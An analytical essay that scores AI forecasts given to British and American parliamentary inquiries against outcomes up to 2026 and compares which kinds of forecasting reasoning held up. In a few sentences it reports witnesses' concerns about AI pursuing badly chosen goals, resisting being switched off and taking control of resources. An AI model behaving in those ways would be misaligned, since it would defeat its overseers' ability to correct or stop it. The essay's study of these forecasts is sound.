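But this objection applies to only part of the record. OpenAI's decision to build GPT-3 didn't guarantee that the model would be able to add. If larger networks had stopped improving, the money would have been wasted. Brockman's forecast of computing power, the one his company could influence most directly, was too high by a factor of at least 50.

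Institutes that study catastrophes have the opposite problem, because anyone who issues enough warnings will sometimes be right. If an institute makes *n* unrelated warnings, each with a chance *p* of coming true, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

The Future of Humanity Institute correctly warned of personalised fraud, but that is weak evidence of its reliability without a count of all its warnings, which nobody has made. An organisation that issued ten independent warnings, each with a 10 per cent chance of coming true, would have a 65 per cent chance of getting at least one right.

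However, Nick Bostrom, who ran the institute, was the most restrained of the three professors at the Lords' first hearing about the near future. He said ten years "may be enough to start to see an impact" from driverless cars, while Wooldridge called the technology solved. Bostrom also doubted that AI would be the main cause of job losses over the decade, and thought offshoring and online shopping might matter more. He advised a general policy for the labour market instead of one aimed at AI. That advice still looks sensible with less than a year of his decade left.

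Learned societies and professional bodies have a good record partly because of how they write their evidence. A panel that consults its members tends to drop claims that some of them dispute, including both the silly ones and the most original. The UKCRC had no outright misses, but one of its correct predictions was that AI would become more common. Its members may have had bolder views that never reached the Lords. Consensus evidence is useful to a minister who wants to know what a whole profession will endorse, but it is a poor way to find out what might surprise everyone.

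The only scored claim from a member of the public was Christopher Brouns's warning about machines that don't want people to turn them off. It was more accurate than the reassurance that Philip Nelson of Research Councils UK gave MPs, but one letter can't show that the public forecasts well.

### Michael Osborne in 2016 and 2023

Few witnesses from the original inquiries were questioned on the same subject again. Osborne returned to the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee in January 2023, eight weeks after ChatGPT's release, and changed his position on several points.

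In 2016 he told MPs that driverless technology would "imminently" threaten jobs driving forklifts, farm vehicles, mining vehicles and lorries between cities. His list was partly right, since mines do use driverless trucks. By 2023 he accepted that driverless vehicles "haven't achieved what we had expected", and he gave good reasons, including rare events on the road, insurance and unsettled law. But he mentioned Elon Musk's failed forecasts and not his own warning to the same committee.

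He was more open about language models, which he said had "massively improved on what people thought would be possible". He admitted to MPs that "we", meaning experts in the field, had underestimated progress in some areas and overestimated it in others, but he didn't say which of his own statements had been wrong.

Osborne identified one of his successes. In 2013 he and Carl Benedikt Frey had given fashion models a 98 per cent probability of automation, and people had laughed. He pointed out that companies now sold digital models that could pose in any clothes. This shows that software can do some of the work, but not that most fashion models have lost their jobs. It is also not evidence about writers, whose jobs the same study had rated as very safe.

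Osborne's view of creative work changed least. He and Frey had written in 2013 that jobs needing a lot of creative intelligence were unlikely to be automated in the coming decades. *Brief for the Canada House of Commons Study* (2023) quotes that sentence and replies that, exactly ten years later, AI was writing, drawing and programming. Yet Osborne told MPs in 2023 that he still expected AI to do more routine work and less creative and social work. He was confident that it wouldn't compete with people at leadership, mentoring, negotiation or persuasion for at least five years. That forecast runs until January 2028, but it already looks doubtful for persuasion, because chatbots have changed people's political views in large experiments.

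Frey and Osborne reconsidered their 2013 study in *Generative AI and the future of work* (2024), which a journal accepted in August 2023. Frey told Fortune (2023) that the new systems produced "sequels rather than breakthroughs". They argued that AI does best when people know what it should optimise, such as the score in a video game, and that nobody knows this for something entirely new. According to the Oxford Internet Institute, Frey expected the obstacles they had described in 2013 to keep limiting automation "in the absence of major breakthroughs".

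The proofs of 2026 are a problem for this view, since disproving an 80-year-old conjecture is original work. Frey and Osborne could answer that a proof is either valid or not, so AI has a clear target in mathematics that it lacks when writing a novel. That would save the argument about optimising, but they would have to admit that work with a clear target can also be original.

Osborne sounded much more worried about the dangers of AI in 2023 than in 2016. In 2016 he said that researchers were making a lot of progress on verifying what learning systems do, and that "we can get there". In 2023 he said that researchers had no idea how to address most of AI's many problems. To illustrate the danger of badly chosen goals, he told MPs about a dog in Paris that received a steak for rescuing a child from the Seine and then began pushing children in. MIRI had made the same point in 2016. Osborne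 also called a scenario in which AI takes control of the world's resources "realistic", although he didn't expect human-level AI soon. He didn't explain what had changed his mind, and nobody had asked him about human extinction in 2016.

### Wendy Hall from 2017 to 2026

Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at the University of Southampton, was finishing a review for the government on how to expand Britain's AI industry when she gave evidence to the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence in 2017. She said repetitive jobs were likely to disappear within 10 to 20 years. She expected new jobs to outnumber the lost ones eventually, but said this wouldn't help lorry drivers in the short term.

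In February 2023 the acting chair of the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee asked her whether AI was roughly where she had thought it would be. She replied that it was hard to know where AI was on the curve, and then said how pleased she was with what the government had done with her review. She didn't compare what she had expected with what had happened.

Hall was franker that October. The Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023) records her telling peers that "it has happened so quickly" and that everything seemed to have changed within months. She changed her emphasis because she thought language models had "sharpened the need for more regulation rather than less", and she was open to a specialist agency to coordinate the existing regulators. But when Lord Lipsey raised the possibility of AI killing everyone, she assured him that it wouldn't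 happen in their lifetimes. She wanted the government to deal with facial recognition and deepfakes first. Osborne and Hall had both worked on AI for years, but the evidence they gave Parliament, nine months apart, differed greatly on the worst case.

By April 2026 Hall was mainly worried about exaggeration. She told the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee that AI was "not moving as quickly as they tell us, even on jobs", and accused Anthropic of crying wolf when it said that its new Mythos model was too dangerous to release. She recalled that OpenAI had said the same of GPT-2 in 2019. She also complained that companies could release anything they liked, which she called an experiment that nobody could undo, and she wanted independent testing before release. These views are consistent, because someone who distrusts a company's warnings has as much reason to distrust its assurances.

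She stood by the recommendations of her 2017 review on data, skills, adoption and leadership, adding that she was "not just saying it because I was one of the co-authors". She didn't mention her forecast about repetitive jobs, which could still come true by 2037. The remark about speed has been only partly right so far. Total employment has held up, as she suggested, but within eight months AI had settled several famous open problems in mathematics.

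## Which kinds of reasoning were most reliable

The most reliable predictions in the evidence came from reasoning about incentives, that is, who would want to use AI and for what. Arguments that something was far off because nobody yet knew how to do it were the least reliable. Predictions that extended a measured trend fell in between. They were right that computing power would grow enormously, but gave little idea of what computers would learn to do.

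Many contributors had no room to give their reasons, so for each of the seven kinds of argument, this section examines one forecast whose reasoning is fairly clear. A single case can show how an argument works or fails, but not how often it succeeds.

### Extending a trend

*Trend extrapolation* means measuring how fast something has been changing and carrying the line forward. The clearest example is Brockman's forecast that the computing power behind the largest training runs would keep growing at its recent rate until 2023. It had already grown 300,000-fold, or slightly more than 18 doublings, which take a little over five years at one every 3.5 months. To extend the line by another five years, or 60 months, a forecaster needs only the doubling time *d*:

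growth = 2^(60/*d*)

Because *d* is in the exponent, a modest error in it has a large effect. Brockman's rate came from OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, an analysis of 15 systems. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) used 123 systems and found slower growth, especially among the largest. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) gives the rate for leading language models since 2020.

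| Systems measured | Doubling time | Growth over five years |
|---|---|---|
| Largest training runs, 2012 to 2018 | 3.5 months | 145,000-fold |
| Most systems, 2010 to 2022 | 5.7 months | 1,500-fold |
| Very largest systems, late 2015 to 2022 | 9.9 months | 67-fold |
| Leading language models, 2020 to 2026 | 5.2 months | 3,000-fold |

The trend ended almost as soon as OpenAI published it. Lyzhov (2021) found in *AI and Compute trend isn't predictive of what is happening* that the computing power used in the largest training runs doubled less than once in the three years to 2021, compared with about ten times in the three years before. GPT-3, the largest run of 2020, used only 1.5 times as much computing power as AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from 2017. Continuing the trend would have required a run about 100 times the size of GPT-3's, costing between $200 million and $1.5 billion.

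AlphaGo Zero was a large part of the problem. It used far more training compute than most other systems of its time, and a trend line that ends on an unusually high point will be too steep. Sevilla and colleagues dealt with this by treating the largest systems as a separate trend, though they weren't confident that the distinction was real.

Growth then picked up again, and since 2020 the computing power used to train leading language models has risen about fivefold a year, according to Epoch AI. But it stayed below the level forecast in 2018. The forecast implied that by mid-2023 the largest training run would use 145,000 times as many calculations as AlphaGo Zero, which took about 2 × 10²³. That would be about 3 × 10²⁸. The first known model above 10²⁶ was Grok-3 in February 2025, according to Epoch AI, so the forecast for 2023 was more than 300 times too high. The miss was bigger than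 the growth rates alone suggest because the forecast started from AlphaGo Zero, which was an unusual system. Grok 4, which Epoch AI lists as the largest known run, used about 5 × 10²⁶, a sixtieth of the amount implied for 2023.

A cost calculation could have revealed the difficulty in 2018. OpenAI thought the largest runs used hardware worth a few million dollars. If chips did ten times as much work per dollar after five years, 145,000 times the computing power would still cost 14,500 times as much. Starting from $5 million, that is more than $70 billion of hardware for one run. OpenAI said that cost would eventually limit the trend. Lohn and Musser (2022) did a similar calculation in *AI and Compute* and concluded that the rate was unsustainable.

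Brockman told the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology that he expected the 3.5-month doubling to continue for five years. In his written statement, he claimed only that "substantial increases in compute each year" were possible over that period, which was correct. The verdict of "partly borne out" applies to the stronger claim.

### What the trend couldn't predict

OpenAI warned that past trends could not show how long the growth would last "or what will happen while it continues", and the second point turned out to be more important.

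In his written statement, Brockman put future abilities in a rough order. He expected the next systems to be able to design drugs and software, run scientific experiments, perform surgery more precisely than surgeons, and direct thousands of driverless cars and drones across a city. He placed writing books and making business deals later, as examples of what general AI would do. He was right about software, but AI was writing books before it could replace surgeons. By February 2023 Amazon was selling more than 200 e-books that named ChatGPT as an author or co-author. Surgeons still control the robots in operating theatres.

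OpenAI's analysis lists the transformer, the network design behind nearly all later language models, in an appendix of important results that needed little computing power. Training it took 0.089 petaflop/s-days, where one petaflop/s-day is a thousand million million calculations a second for a day. AlphaGo Zero, which played Go, took about 20,000 times as much, so a minister who followed only the biggest training runs in 2017 would have missed the transformer.

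The trend was useful for predicting that much larger networks were coming. To predict that they would also be able to do more, Brockman needed a second argument, that the same kind of network had kept gaining abilities as it grew. That argument was also an extrapolation, and it proved more reliable than the numerical one.

### Jack Clark's request to Congress

OpenAI could extend the trend only because it had measured it. Two months before Brockman's appearance, his colleague Jack Clark asked Congress to have the government take such measurements. *Written Testimony of Jack Clark* (2018) describes what he could not find out while helping to produce the AI Index, Stanford's yearly collection of statistics. Driverless car companies kept their performance figures secret. There were no standard settings for testing robots, little information on where governments and companies were using AI, and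 little coordinated work on whether it was ready for hospitals.

He suggested more public competitions and long-term funding for measurement, with one agency in charge, perhaps the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). He also wondered about reviving the Office of Technology Assessment, which wrote more than 700 reports for Congress between 1972 and 1995. He reasoned that officials who measured AI themselves would depend less on witnesses like him.

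Much of the measurement came, but slowly. Federal rules have required companies to report crashes involving automated driving since June 2021. In September 2023, the Census Bureau began asking businesses about AI every two weeks. A law passed in January 2021 required NIST to work on AI risks, and in late 2023 an institute within NIST began preparing to test advanced models. The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025 but kept the testing.

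Congress never revived the Office of Technology Assessment. The House proposed $6 million for it in 2019, but the final budget didn't include the money. Instead, the Government Accountability Office expanded its science team that year, with Tim Persons as one of the team's leaders.

Clark asked for forecasts as well as measurements, but Congress and the agencies have acted mainly on the measurements. No American agency seems to publish regular, dated forecasts of what AI will be able to do, and most of this work comes from private research groups such as Epoch AI.

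### Comparing AI with earlier technologies

Businesses told the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence that new jobs would replace lost ones, as in the industrial revolution of the nineteenth century. Their forecast of little net loss of jobs has been right so far. Machines had not caused the mass unemployment that people had also feared in the 1930s, in 1949, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned of "an industrial revolution of unmitigated cruelty", or in the 1960s, when President Johnson set up a commission on the subject.

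Comparing AI to earlier technologies is a decent way to argue because it uses a lot of history. Its weakness is that someone has to decide which technology AI resembles. The committee compared AI to electricity, which began with a few niche uses and spread to almost everything. It also mentioned computers, which spread through offices in the 1970s and 1980s with so little visible effect on productivity that economists still argue about the reason. Some think the gains arrived late, in the 1990s. A forecaster could use the same history to predict a boom, a disappointment or a long delay.

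The comparison with GM crops proved only partly right, because more than a billion people wanted a chatbot, while shoppers had little reason to want GM tomatoes.

### Comparing AI with its own past booms

No contributor used the history of AI winters to make a forecast that can be scored. The closest was the Lords committee's own conclusion that the excitement about AI was unlikely to last indefinitely. Investors' enthusiasm did cool in late 2026, so the committee deserves some credit, but AI kept improving.

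Historical figures show why investors' moods were a poor guide. OpenAI later extended its analysis back to 1959 and found that the computing power used to train learning systems had doubled about every two years until 2012. The AI winters had only a small effect on this growth. Sevilla and colleagues got a similar figure, 21 months, for 1952 to 2010, though their data included only 19 systems.

The history is also less clear-cut than the argument requires. Muehlhauser concluded in his 2016 study of past AI forecasts that the hype peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that later accounts often exaggerated it by leaving out the moderate predictions that many researchers had made. A few researchers remembered the first winter as a "boomtime". He also found that the excitement of the 1980s was mostly about useful expert systems, not machines as intelligent as people. If he is right, researchers promised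 general AI and failed to deliver it in only one boom, not two, which is weak evidence of a pattern.

### "Nobody knows how, so it must be far off"

Wooldridge told the Lords that he saw no path to general AI and expected progress to be limited to closely defined tasks, but that forecast was wrong.

Others told the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence that no AI system had common sense, or could easily use what it had learned in one situation to handle an unrelated one. The Foundation for Responsible Robotics thought researchers might pick "all the low hanging fruit", after which the technology would level off. Some witnesses doubted that deep learning could keep advancing as quickly, and there were signs that growth in cheap computing power was slowing. These obstacles were real, but the committee also noted that DeepMind had got its Go system to play chess, an early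 sign that the method was more general than any one program.

None of this shows how soon somebody will find a way. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that researchers have a 5 per cent chance each year of finding a method that works. The chance that they find it within ten years is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40 per cent

In nine of those ten years, an expert might still honestly say that nobody knows how. The argument works only if the yearly chance of finding a method is very small or the method would take a long time to develop, and contributors rarely gave a reason to believe either.

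### Breaking jobs into tasks

Nesta's theory about which tasks computers would find hard was sensible, but its forecast about creative work was not borne out.

An analysis of this kind combines a description of what people do at work with a description of what computers can do. People's work changes slowly, and researchers can check the description by asking them about it, but the description of what computers can do went out of date within a few years. Economists had argued about whether to count whole jobs or separate tasks, though both methods depended on the description of what computers can do.

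The Royal College of Radiologists' forecast about breast screening was more accurate. It concerned a single task in an existing service and could come true with only a small improvement to software that already existed.

Adding tasks up into national totals made the results less reliable. Clark quoted two forecasts for 2020: the World Economic Forum expected AI to destroy 7 million jobs and create 2 million, a net loss of 5 million, while the consultancy Gartner expected it to destroy 1.8 million and create 2.3 million, a net gain of half a million. For 2030, Clark quoted ranges from McKinsey that allow anything from a net loss of 245 million jobs to a net gain of 490 million. At the June hearing of the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology, Congressman Marc Veasey said of Gartner's 2.3 million new jobs, "that's a lot of jobs", and mentioned none of the other figures.

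### Asking the experts

MIRI told the White House that most experts expected AI to eventually surpass people in general reasoning. That claim is too vague to score, partly because the experts agreed on little more than that it would happen eventually.

Some polls measured what people suspected more than what they knew. The Lords committee cited a survey at a 2017 security conference in which 62 per cent of attendees believed hackers were already using machine learning. But Mark Briers had seen no AI malware on company networks.

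A survey that asks about specific abilities is much more useful. In 2016 Grace and colleagues wrote to 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 replied. For each milestone, respondents estimated the chance that AI would reach it by various dates. The table shows the date at which the chance reached 50 per cent in their combined answers.

| Milestone | Even odds by | Position in December 2026 |
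|---|---|---|
| Translate as well as a fluent amateur | 2024 | Reached, roughly on time |
| Write a good school history essay | 2026 | Reached about three years early |
| Drive a lorry | 2027 | Reached on some American routes |
| Match the best students in the Putnam mathematics competition | About 2050 | Reached about 25 years early |
| Prove theorems good enough for top journals | About 2060 | Largely reached, more than 30 years early |

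The researchers surveyed were badly wrong about mathematics, but their forecast for essays was good. None of the witnesses who discussed language with the Lords gave a forecast as precise as the survey's "a decent school essay by 2026". A member of the Lords would have learned more about language models from the survey than from any of the hearings.

Answers in the same survey also depended heavily on how the question was framed. The researchers gave even odds that machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2061, but gave the same odds for every *occupation* only by 2138. Since occupations consist of tasks, the two dates should be close together. The answers also shift with recent events. When Grace and colleagues repeated the survey in 2023 with 2,778 researchers, the date for every task was 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey.

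Armstrong and Sotala had found other reasons for caution in 2012, when they collected 95 dated predictions of human-level AI and saw no clear difference between those of experts and those of amateurs. More than a third of the predictions put it 15 to 25 years ahead, regardless of when they were made. Some of the evidence to the inquiries used similar periods. The Electronic Frontier Foundation wrote of 10 to 30 years, Bryson of 5 to 20, and the UKCRC, Deloitte and Wendy Hall of 10 to 20. Such periods are short enough to interest politicians but long enough that the forecaster won't soon be proved wrong. However, the Lords had asked about 5, 10 and 20 years, which explains some of the similarity.

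### Asking who would want to use it

NCC Group correctly forecast that criminals would use AI once doing so was profitable. It told the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence that it would soon be profitable because tools were becoming easier to get, data sets were growing and more people had the skills. The forecast did not depend on any particular discovery, so it held even though NCC Group did not foresee that language models would write criminals' emails.

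Another company, 10x Future Technology, reasoned in the same way, predicting that criminals would sabotage AI training data because its growing value would give them a motive. People do now sabotage training data, but the best-known example involves artists rather than criminals. They use Nightshade, a tool that University of Chicago researchers released in January 2024, to alter their pictures so that models trained on them without permission learn the wrong things.

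Incentives are not enough when the ability is missing. Car companies had billions of dollars at stake in putting driverless taxis on the road by 2021, and most of them failed. Reasoning from incentives also can't be used to predict dates. Its record is good partly because contributors mostly used it for harms, which were easier to predict.

### How this compares with research on forecasting

The best-known study of expert forecasts is Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Over about 20 years he collected more than 80,000 forecasts from 284 experts on politics and economics. Most questions had three possible answers, such as rise, fall or stay about the same. On average the experts did little or no better than someone who gave each answer the same probability, and worse than simple statistical rules that extended recent trends.

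Tetlock also found that people who drew on many ideas forecast better than those who explained everything with one big idea. The inquiries don't fit this pattern very well. Brockman built his case on what he called "a single, simple idea", the neural network, and predicted the progress of AI better than more flexible witnesses. But Tetlock acknowledged that people with one big idea are sometimes spectacularly right, and one such case is too little evidence to reject his finding.

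In a more recent test, held between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people for forecasts about AI itself, as well as climate, nuclear weapons and disease. Some were experts in these fields, and others were "superforecasters", people with proven forecasting records. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that 38 of the 172 questions had answers by mid-2025.

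Both groups expected far too little from AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* gives the probabilities they had assigned to the actual outcomes of four questions. Three were about scores on standard language model tests, and the fourth was about a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI achieved in July 2025.

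| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold medal by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

If these are treated as yes-or-no forecasts, the average Brier score is about 0.58 for the experts and 0.82 for the superforecasters, where lower is better. Answering 50 per cent every time would have scored 0.25. Both groups answered in 2022, two years after GPT-3's release, which makes Wooldridge's caution in 2017 look less unusual.

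The same forecasters were too hopeful about climate technology. They expected machines to remove at least 320,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, but the machines removed 10,000. The British evidence similarly overestimated progress in driverless cars and underestimated it in language models.

Across all 38 questions, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and neither group's members individually beat a rule that extended the current trend. The median forecast of the whole group was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it didn't beat the rule either. The Forecasting Research Institute points out that many questions concerned slow changes or unlikely events, which favour simple rules. Still, Tetlock's study and this one both support trend extrapolation, and they cover many more forecasts than the inquiries do.

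The institute also found no link between people's accuracy on these questions and their views on the risk of catastrophe by 2100. The contributors who have done best so far may therefore be no better than the others on the Lords' twenty-year questions, which can be checked in 2037.

### Leaving out language models

A sceptic could say that the kind of argument people used hardly matters, because a single surprise, the success of language models, made anyone who had expected large networks to improve look right. One way to check is to replace each example with one that doesn't depend on language models.

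| Argument | First example | Without language models |
|---|---|---|
| Incentives | NCC Group on criminals: borne out | Accenture and others on faked news, judged on voices and video: borne out |
| Earlier technologies | Businesses on total jobs: borne out | The same claim in September 2022: borne out |
| Trend extrapolation | Brockman on computing power: partly borne out | UKCRC on AI becoming more common: borne out, but easy |
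| Tasks | Nesta on creative work: not borne out | Royal College of Radiologists on breast screening: partly borne out |
| Past AI booms | Lords committee on excitement fading: partly right | Driverless cars: a good fit |
| No known method | Wooldridge on narrow tasks: not borne out | Harvey on scans: not borne out |
| Expert opinion | MIRI on general reasoning: too vague to score | No scored example |

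The top and bottom of the list hardly change. When the Lords' five-year horizon ended, British unemployment was close to its lowest rate since 1974, so the accuracy of the businesses' forecast did not depend on language models. Hugh Harvey based his forecast about hospitals partly on knowing of no examples in 2017, which is close to Wooldridge's reasoning, and his forecast failed too.

Trend extrapolation looks much less reliable if language models are excluded, because the remaining example is a forecast that almost anyone could have made. A bolder forecast would probably have failed. For example, anyone who extrapolated from the rapid progress in DARPA's driverless car races between 2004 and 2007 would have expected driverless taxis everywhere by about 2015.

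Task analysis and comparison with past booms both look more reliable if language models are left out. Investors put large sums into driverless cars and lost patience around 2022, and several companies closed, much as the history of AI winters would suggest. The technology still kept improving, as Waymo's growth shows.

The ten scored claims that were not borne out support the same conclusion. Five failed because of language models: Wooldridge on narrow tasks, Wooldridge and Li on brain science, Koene on data and processing power, Deloitte on low-paid work and Nesta on creativity. The other five, which would have failed anyway, are Harvey's forecast, the two forecasts about call centres, and the government's aims for driverless cars and for the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. The call-centre forecasts and the aim for driverless cars expected change too soon, so a general rule of "expect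 more from AI" would have made them worse.
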